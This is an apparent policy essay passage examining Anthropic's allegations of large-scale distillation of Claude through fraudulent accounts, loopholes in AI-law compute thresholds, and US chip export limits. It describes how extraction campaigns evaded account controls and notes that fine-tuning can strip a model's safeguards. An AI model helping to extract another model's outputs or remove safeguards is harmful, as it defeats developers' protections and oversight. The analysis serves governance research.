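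Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accused and used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, but it published little that an outsider could check. The count of accounts is probably more reliable than the company names, because Anthropic runs the service and can see which accounts behave alike. Linking those accounts to a particular company requires more inference, especially when the access goes through a reseller.

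Lichtenberg (2026) covered the accusation the next day in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, which includes no reply from any of the three. He reports that sceptics online pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it collected data, including in a case about content scraped from Reddit. Those accusations have no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent, though they may make the complaint look hypocritical. The Chinese government replied only after a later accusation, about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

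In February, Anthropic said it had built software to recognise distillation requests and groups of coordinated accounts, and was sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It had also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types that fraudsters used most. It was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. It gave no figures for how many fraudulent accounts these measures catch or how many honest customers they affect.

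The accusations grew after that. In June Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies, and it attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026, a summary of a news report). Anthropic also alleged that companies had passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). Better detection could explain part of the increase, but if the figures are even roughly right, the measures announced in February did not end large-scale account splitting.

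### Identity checks, privacy and access

Stricter identity checks would make each extra account more expensive. If checking identity documents raised the cost of setting up a usable account from $2 to $50, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million instead of $48,000. This would deter a small reseller, but perhaps not a large company that expected to save more than that on developing a model. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and access keys, and a thief who uses a real customer's account would not have to pass a new check.

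Real people can also lend their identities. A few weeks after his first trip, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy checks for him. Asking them for identification at the counter would have established who they were, but not that the cash was Ratzlaf's.

Honest users would bear much of the burden of identity checks. People ask AI models about their health, debts and employers, and a company that stored identity documents with those conversations would be an attractive target for thieves and governments. Some people have no acceptable documents or live where it is dangerous to ask certain questions under their own name. Tighter checks on education, security research and startup accounts also affect students and small organisations, which may find it harder than a large firm to prove who they are.

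The rule on cashier's checks suggests a compromise in which only users above a certain volume have to identify themselves. But users could again split their activity across accounts to stay below the threshold. At an average of 700 exchanges per account, a threshold low enough to catch them would also include many ordinary developers. A better trigger would be evidence that accounts are acting together, such as a shared payment card or the same unusual request from hundreds of them. The company could then demand identification from only that group. It would sometimes suspect the wrong people, such as students working on the same assignment, so it would need a quick way for them to appeal.

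Legal penalties made the structuring law effective, but they are harder to apply here. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three companies when Lichtenberg wrote, and a US court order has limited force against a company based in China. A reseller with staff, bank accounts or servers in a country that would enforce the order is easier to penalize, and closing one could remove thousands of accounts at once.

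## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The distillation described in Anthropic's allegations would spare a company much of the computing used to train the stronger model. The main laws on advanced AI base their thresholds on that kind of computing. In the European Union, California and New York, developers take on extra duties once they train a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

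Developers may train and sell models that exceed these training-compute thresholds, but they then have to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents, among other things. Lawmakers use FLOP as a proxy for the dangerous capabilities they are worried about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How developers estimate training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each text token of training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of text tokens, the total is

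training compute ≈ 6 × P × D.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion text tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training one with 200 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between the two.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommends this formula for dense language models, which use all their parameters on every text token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those P is the number in use. Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the model's size. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

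A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can do up to 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

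The 50% figure is an assumption, and assuming 40% instead would lower the estimate by a fifth. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, so an honest report of 9.9 × 10²⁴ could describe a model that took 1.29 × 10²⁵. Some margin is unavoidable because the first estimate comes before training, but it also lets developers choose the assumption that suits them, as JPMorgan's investment office could with its risk model. Developers have to document their assumptions, which makes such a choice easier to question later.

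Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same, however precise the numbers it uses. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, but a developer can't shrink its training-compute figure by counting such an operation as half of a normal one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, recommends the same rule.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two estimates. It adds that a company that rents out chips could confirm the total without seeing the model. That company's usage records would provide an independent check that buyers of text tokens lack, but a developer that owns its chips has no such supplier.

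### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who makes the estimate | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Further condition for the heaviest duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

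The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the training compute before the main training run, so the notice may be due before the model exists.

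The EU count is cumulative. It includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and the computing used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Splitting the training into stages doesn't lower the count, because the Commission treats everything the same developer does from the start of the main run as part of one model. The count leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the computing used to generate data that anyone can download.

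Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest by showing that the model is well short of the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can therefore cover such a model even if its training compute was undercounted, whatever the route.

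The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its threshold to the total compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but also any laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and has no revenue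 yet.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The United States set the first threshold of this kind in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had exceeded the threshold by the end of 2024.

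### Arguments for and against the proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that these limits are fairly hard to get around. For a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, which is generally less dangerous. In the earlier inequality between cost and gain, the developer's cost of a lower reading therefore includes the lost capability. By contrast, the trader at Mango Markets could inflate a price for half an hour without changing anything about the collateral.

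This defence depends on the words "for a given design and training method". It doesn't cover a developer who gets the same capability with less compute, or by a method that the compute count leaves out.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and others, also lists some practical advantages. Others can check a developer's estimate after training. Reaching the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. The paper recommends using the threshold as a filter to select models for closer examination, and doesn't claim that compute measures danger precisely. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a point nobody could have predicted from a smooth curve.

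Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP, so thresholds do not account for them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her position as being that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Cohere has an interest here because it would have to comply with any rule that covered its models, but that does not make these objections invalid.

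Later evidence supports part of Hooker's case. When lawmakers drafted the EU Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, generated data and training in step-by-step reasoning. Erben and colleagues defend the threshold but accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

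They reply that other measures are less useful to a developer who needs to know in advance whether to prepare for an evaluation. A capability test requires a finished model, and its result depends on the testers' skill and effort. A count of users is available even later.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because he questioned whether cost and computation should decide which models the state regulates. The experts he then convened published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They accepted training compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but advised lawmakers to combine it with others, such as a model's capabilities and its effects once people use it. SB 53 uses revenue as a second measure, but revenue is a better indicator of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of danger.

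Most people on both sides would accept compute as a first filter. They disagree about how much harm results when the filter misses a dangerous model, which depends on what else the law provides. The EU can still designate a model that the filter misses, but SB 53 gives California no such power, so a mistake in the compute count matters more there.

### Four undercounted routes

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that make a model more capable than one would expect from its counted compute. Developers use all four for ordinary reasons, mainly to save money. The table compares Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates and proposals with the rules in the EU and California.

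| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed patch | EU rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An extra 15% of compute measurably improves a model | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | Counts all fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts fine-tuning by the developer |
| Reusing a model as a teacher, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover students of teachers above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 | Leaves out the teacher's training | Does not mention it |
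| Enlarging a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ | Counts the original model's training but doesn't adjust for the saving | Probably counts it as a material modification |
| More computing at the time of use | About 100 times less training compute | Convert the extra computing into training compute | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about the 2023 US order, the EU Act and California's vetoed bill. The EU guidelines and SB 53 later closed some of the gaps.

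### Fine-tuning

The US order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. A developer could have trained a model to just below the limit, continued training it and argued that the extra computing was separate. California's vetoed bill had a related gap, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10²⁶.

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and the website Hugging Face already offered more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked for the smallest amount that would reliably make a model better. In earlier experiments, a model's average prediction error varied by about 1% through chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. If the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, this takes

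0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded to 15%. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 15% is $15 million, far beyond the budget of a hobbyist.

The calculation concerns average error on general text, which is the wrong measure for a safety limit. A developer could add one dangerous skill with a small amount of specialised data and hardly change that average. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

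The EU counts all the original developer's fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, but an outsider who modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the outsider can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

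This exempts the many people who adapt a model for customer service or translation, but also anyone who uses a little compute to remove the model's safeguards. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can defeat protections built into a model, although a company that hosts the model can keep its external controls. The danger in such cases is that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, which has little to do with how much compute the modification used. Lowering the threshold would fix this only if it then covered almost everyone who modifies a model.

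### Distillation and larger models

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a stronger teacher model helps train a new student model, with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model helps teach a new one, which may outperform its teacher. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier models to speed up a new training run.

The evidence for their estimate of a tenfold saving is weaker than it looks. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched the performance of others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the larger figures come from students a tenth the size of their teachers, but smaller students are usually less capable too. A kickstarted model reached its target in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match the old one, and by a factor of two to five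 when it had to surpass it. The kickstarting and reincarnation results come from reinforcement learning and may not carry over to language models.

The EU guidelines leave this route largely open. A developer has to count the compute that the teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. This makes some sense, because the developer may not know how much compute a competitor's model took. But most of the ability that the student gains from the teacher comes from the teacher's training.

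Pistillo and Villalobos propose applying the duties to any model distilled from a teacher model above the threshold, even if the teacher never left the company. A model's origin would then count as well as its own training compute. This would work for companies that distil their own models and keep proper records, but a company that secretly trained on a competitor's answers would have to admit it to comply.

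The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from one above the compute threshold if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. This condition would have excluded models made by students and hobbyists while covering the large commercial models that distillation makes cheaper.

They propose instead to lower the threshold by the amount of compute that a technique saves. They propose the same for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Studies found savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method, but mostly on small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2.

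The EU has dealt with one of the two problems that model expansion raises. A developer who reuses existing parameters must add the compute used to train them, so a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then expanded with another 6 × 10²⁴ counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵. But the EU does not adjust for a model whose total compute stays below the threshold and that still performs as well as one above it.

An adjustment would require a separate threshold for each technique, much as Ethereum sets a separate price for each operation. Ethereum's developers can time an operation on their own computers, but regulators would have to estimate how much compute is saved by methods that companies keep secret. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by describing its method differently. It also seems unfair to single out two techniques when any better training method has the same effect. Designating a capable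 model individually is slower, but it doesn't require the Commission to know how the developer made it.

### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's results without more training compute by having it do more work on each question. The model might reason for longer, or write hundreds of answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that on a set of mathematics problems, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. More generally, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that up to a million times more compute per answer can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase.

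One proposal would convert the extra computing used to run a model into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to write each text token. If its developer used 10¹⁴ FLOP per token instead, the proposal would treat it as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

According to the paper, this route may take too much compute to become common. In the example, the developer saves almost 10²⁶ FLOP in training but uses an extra 10¹⁴ FLOP on every text token. The extra compute cancels the saving after about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular service could reach that total quickly. A small group with one harmful project might need only a few thousand answers, so the route takes the least extra compute for some of the people lawmakers should worry about most.

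A conversion would be hard to apply because the computing happens after the developer sells the model. The developer trains one model, but a customer can run it once or ten thousand times on the same question. Unless the developer controls every copy, it can't report a single figure for that use. Evaluating each model with a generous amount of computing per question would make more sense, because the test would then reflect what a determined user could achieve, but this helps only with models already selected for evaluation.

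Ansari finds no training-compute regime that imposes a duty based on the computing done when a model is used. He reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict that computing and concludes that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. This is encouraging only for cooperative companies, because he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a government that runs the models itself and wants to avoid the controls. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

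His evidence comes from large commercial services. Developers can now compress capable models enough to run on a consumer's own computer, where no company sees the questions. Monitoring the services more closely would not reach those users. It would also reduce everyone else's privacy, because inspecting individual requests, unlike inspecting a company's training run, shows a regulator what people are asking.

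### Cheaper training under a fixed number

A fixed FLOP threshold can also become outdated when nobody is trying to avoid it. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so equally dangerous models appear further and further below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers spend more on training, so models that are no longer exceptional exceed it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better methods have had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that trend continued after the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, a capability that then took 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 1.25 × 10²⁴ by September 2026, an eighth as much. The paper also reports that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year until May 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown more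 than twentyfold over the same 27 months. These are extrapolations, but they show how quickly a fixed threshold can become too high to catch a given capability and too low relative to the largest training runs.

Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold therefore depends on what the threshold is for. If 10²⁵ is meant to mark the point at which a model could help with a serious attack, the falling amount of compute needed to train such a model is a reason to lower it. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, the growing amount of compute used to train those models is a reason to raise it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it does not have a fixed level in mind. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models.

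That reading supports a higher number, but raising it would release some models from their duties because competitors have built better ones, even though the released models are no safer than before. The comparison makes sense if regulators have few staff and want to study new risks first, but by itself it doesn't protect against older capabilities that become cheap and common.

About 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI data cited by Pistillo and Villalobos. That was already the upper end of the range that Erben and colleagues recommend, and the true number may have been higher because many developers don't publish their figures. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months, but the exact current total is unknown.

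The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and experts and EU governments have urged it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which might have provided an alternative to compute. By April the Commission had not committed to a new figure. The changes to the Act that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described in July don't include a new threshold, and Ansari still lists 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September.

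A threshold that automatically followed the frontier would need less attention, but developers would find it hard to plan for. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use next year but not how much its competitors will use, so it could not tell in advance whether its model would be among the top 20. A fixed threshold, reviewed once a year with notice of any change, would be less precise but much easier to comply with. California's law provides for annual recommendations on its definitions, starting in 2027.

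### Evidence of deliberate evasion

There appears to be no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below a training-compute threshold to avoid the legal duties. Pistillo and Villalobos explain how it could happen, and quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a FLOP threshold rewards developers for optimising models to fall below it, but they don't name anyone who has done so. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged are not examples, since the desire to develop models more cheaply is enough to explain them.

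Evasion would be hard to identify from training records, because a company that distils its model to save $50 million may end up with the same records as one that distils it to escape an evaluation. An unusual number of models just below the threshold might suggest evasion, as with bank deposits of $9,500 where the reporting threshold is $10,000. But such a cluster would be hard to see, because the permitted error is 30% and many developers publish nothing. Internal messages or testimony from staff would be better evidence of a company's purpose.

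The incentive to stay under the threshold may also be weak for the largest developers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs around $100 million. Companies that spend that much to have the best model are unlikely to accept a worse one to save on testing and paperwork, though they might use a technique that saves on both. The incentive is probably stronger for a developer that would only just cross the threshold and has no safety team to handle the new duties.

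The lack of known cases is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because until recently hardly anyone could have found one. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect.

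Those staff can question a developer about a figure it has declared. An undeclared training run is harder to find, and Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large groups of chips and protecting whistleblowers. Reports from employees may be the cheapest way to find a hidden run, provided that employees can make them without losing their jobs.

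## Chip export limits and chips designed to fit under them

Chip makers have deliberately designed products to fit under compute limits, which no AI developer is known to have done. The chip makers' filings to investors describe what happened next.

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US government to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance as the reasons. The Bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, limits what each chip can do because it can't measure how much a chip will help a foreign army.

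### What the rules measure

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several precisions, its highest score counts. The 2022 rule used an earlier version of this formula. The Bureau tightened the definition a year later, after companies pointed out that the industry did not use the word "operation" consistently.

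Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. Limiting it helps prevent chipmakers from evading a TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 20. If it were split into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 on 80 square millimetres, each would pass a TPP limit of 4,800 but still have a density of 20.

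Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate between chips, and memory bandwidth is the rate between a chip and the memory that holds a model's parameters. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that a higher TPP makes training faster and cheaper, while more memory bandwidth allows larger models and more efficient use of the chip.

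The table lists the limits alongside the chips they affected. AMD makes the MI325X, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, makes the rest. The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The figures for the older chips are their commonly reported specifications, with densities calculated from the size of the silicon.

| Limit or chip | TPP | Density | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
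|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022:** licence needed at both values | 4,800 | No limit | 600 GB/s | No limit |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| **October 2023:** licence needed at either combination | 4,800, or 1,600 with the density shown | 5.92 | No limit | No limit |
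| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| **April 2025:** licence needed for the H20 and chips that match its bandwidth | No new limit | No new limit | The H20's | The H20's |
| **January 2026:** case-by-case review below both values | 21,000 | No limit | No limit | 6,500 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | 20,800 | – | – | 6,000 GB/s |

Officials use the 2026 values to decide how to review a licence application, but the 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence.

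### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 on the performance measure and 600 GB/s on its links to other chips. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence. The A100, a chip from 2020, only just reached both values, so the Bureau seems to have set them to cover that chip.

The rule covered only chips that reached both values, so lowering either one was enough to avoid it. By May 2023 Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800 in China. They matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but their links ran at 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, so the reduction had to be one that buyers couldn't reverse by changing settings.

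Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Suppose each step of training takes an H100 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of exchange. If the exchange takes 45 milliseconds on an H800, the step takes 125 milliseconds instead of 100. A developer can offset the delay by buying a quarter more chips or by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

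The US government announced a new rule on 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says officials had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Fortune (2024) describes Nvidia's compliant chips as offering the same advanced capabilities, which overstates the case because their links are slower. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* calls the two chips workarounds.

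The new rule covered the A800 and H800 along with the chips they replaced, as Nvidia told investors the same day. Regulators could not recall the chips already in China. A slow response therefore does more harm with chip export limits than with a training-compute threshold, where a regulator can still impose duties on a model after its release.

### Less arithmetic: the H20

The 2023 rule dropped the test of links between chips. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, says the density limit "is designed to preempt future workarounds".

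The Bureau also added a lighter requirement for data-centre chips just below the limit. Exporters had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a licence. The requirement applied from a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and from 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

By February 2024 Nvidia was shipping new chips to China that needed no licence, according to Fortune. The best known, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. This put it just below the notification tier as well as the main limit, almost certainly by design.

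This time Nvidia had to reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, so the training step in the example would take it about 555 milliseconds instead of 100. The density limit also raised costs, because a chip can have a low density only if it uses a lot of expensive silicon to do little work. But the new rule didn't limit bandwidth. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's, and its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's.

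The 2023 rule seems to have reduced Nvidia's sales in China at first. Fortune reports that China had supplied as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and that the company then expected a mid-single-digit percentage. Demand for the H20 later grew, and Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025, about 12% of its data-centre revenue.

### Why a chip with a low score could run models well

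TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time waiting for data. To generate one token, it has to read all the parameters in use from memory, and it does only about two operations with each.

To generate one text token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters must read 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for the reading and about half a millisecond for the arithmetic. An H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds for the reading and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H20 can therefore generate up to 57 tokens per second and the H100 up to 48, even though the H100 has nearly seven times the TPP.

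The H20 loses this lead when serving many users at once. A chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but it has to do the arithmetic for each user separately. In this simplified example, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 users and is more than four times as fast at 200. A real service also has to read each user's earlier conversation from memory, which helps the H20.

Training resembles the case with many users because the chip processes large batches of text together and spends most of its time on arithmetic. The limit of 4,800 therefore counted what matters most for training but undercounted what matters for running models, much as Ethereum's early price list undercounted disk reads. The gap became more important as models began to reason for longer and write more tokens per question.

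### Licences since 2025

On 9 April 2025, just under 18 months after the second rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had dropped its limit on interconnect bandwidth in 2023 and had never limited memory bandwidth before.

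The stated reason for requiring a licence for the H20 was that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence. Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20s and related purchase commitments.

Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 that the US began granting H20 licences in August 2025, but that the Chinese government restricted sales of the chip. Chinese officials had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, and Nvidia denied that it did.

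On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the much stronger H200 and MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications for these and weaker chips case by case, rather than refusing them by default.

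The US began granting H200 licences in February 2026, but China again restricted purchases. In the July quarter, H200s shipped under the licences brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In August, Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

### Compliance or loophole

Nvidia obeyed the text of each rule, which is not cheating. Any limit permits some sales, and somebody will always make them. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia says it is incorrect to allege that the company satisfies the letter of the rules but not their "spirit", or that legitimate business exploits "loopholes".

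The designs were arguably ordinary compliance, because they left Chinese customers with weaker chips, which was the point of the limits. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded chips. The regulator had its own reasons to complain, but the complaint would make little sense if the chips were as good as the originals.

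The opposing case is that buyers still got the capability the US wanted to deny them. This is persuasive for the A800 and H800, because the government was concerned about the training of advanced models, and these chips kept their full arithmetic performance and lost only some of the speed at which they exchange data with each other. The Bureau's own finding that their capability was nearly comparable to that of the restricted chips supports this reading.

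Whether the H20 defeated the 2023 rule is harder to judge. The rule was mainly meant to limit training, and by that standard it worked, since the H20 was several times slower than the chip it replaced. But the Bureau had also warned about militaries using AI models to help make decisions, which requires running models rather than training them. The H20 defeated the rule only if the rule was also meant to limit that use, which its numerical limits did little to restrict.

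### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is a separate problem that a better formula wouldn't solve. When somebody ships restricted H100s to China through a third country under false papers, the chips have been classified correctly and the exporter has broken the law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this risk separately in 2023 by requiring licences for exports to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad.

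A Chinese company can also rent computing from a data centre abroad, so the chip never enters China. A commenter raised this with the Bureau after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau said it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. The 2026 rule makes applicants list remote users in China and several other countries, but only for the chips covered by their application. In August 2026, Congress was still considering a bill that could ban cloud services for companies with a Chinese parent, according to Nvidia.

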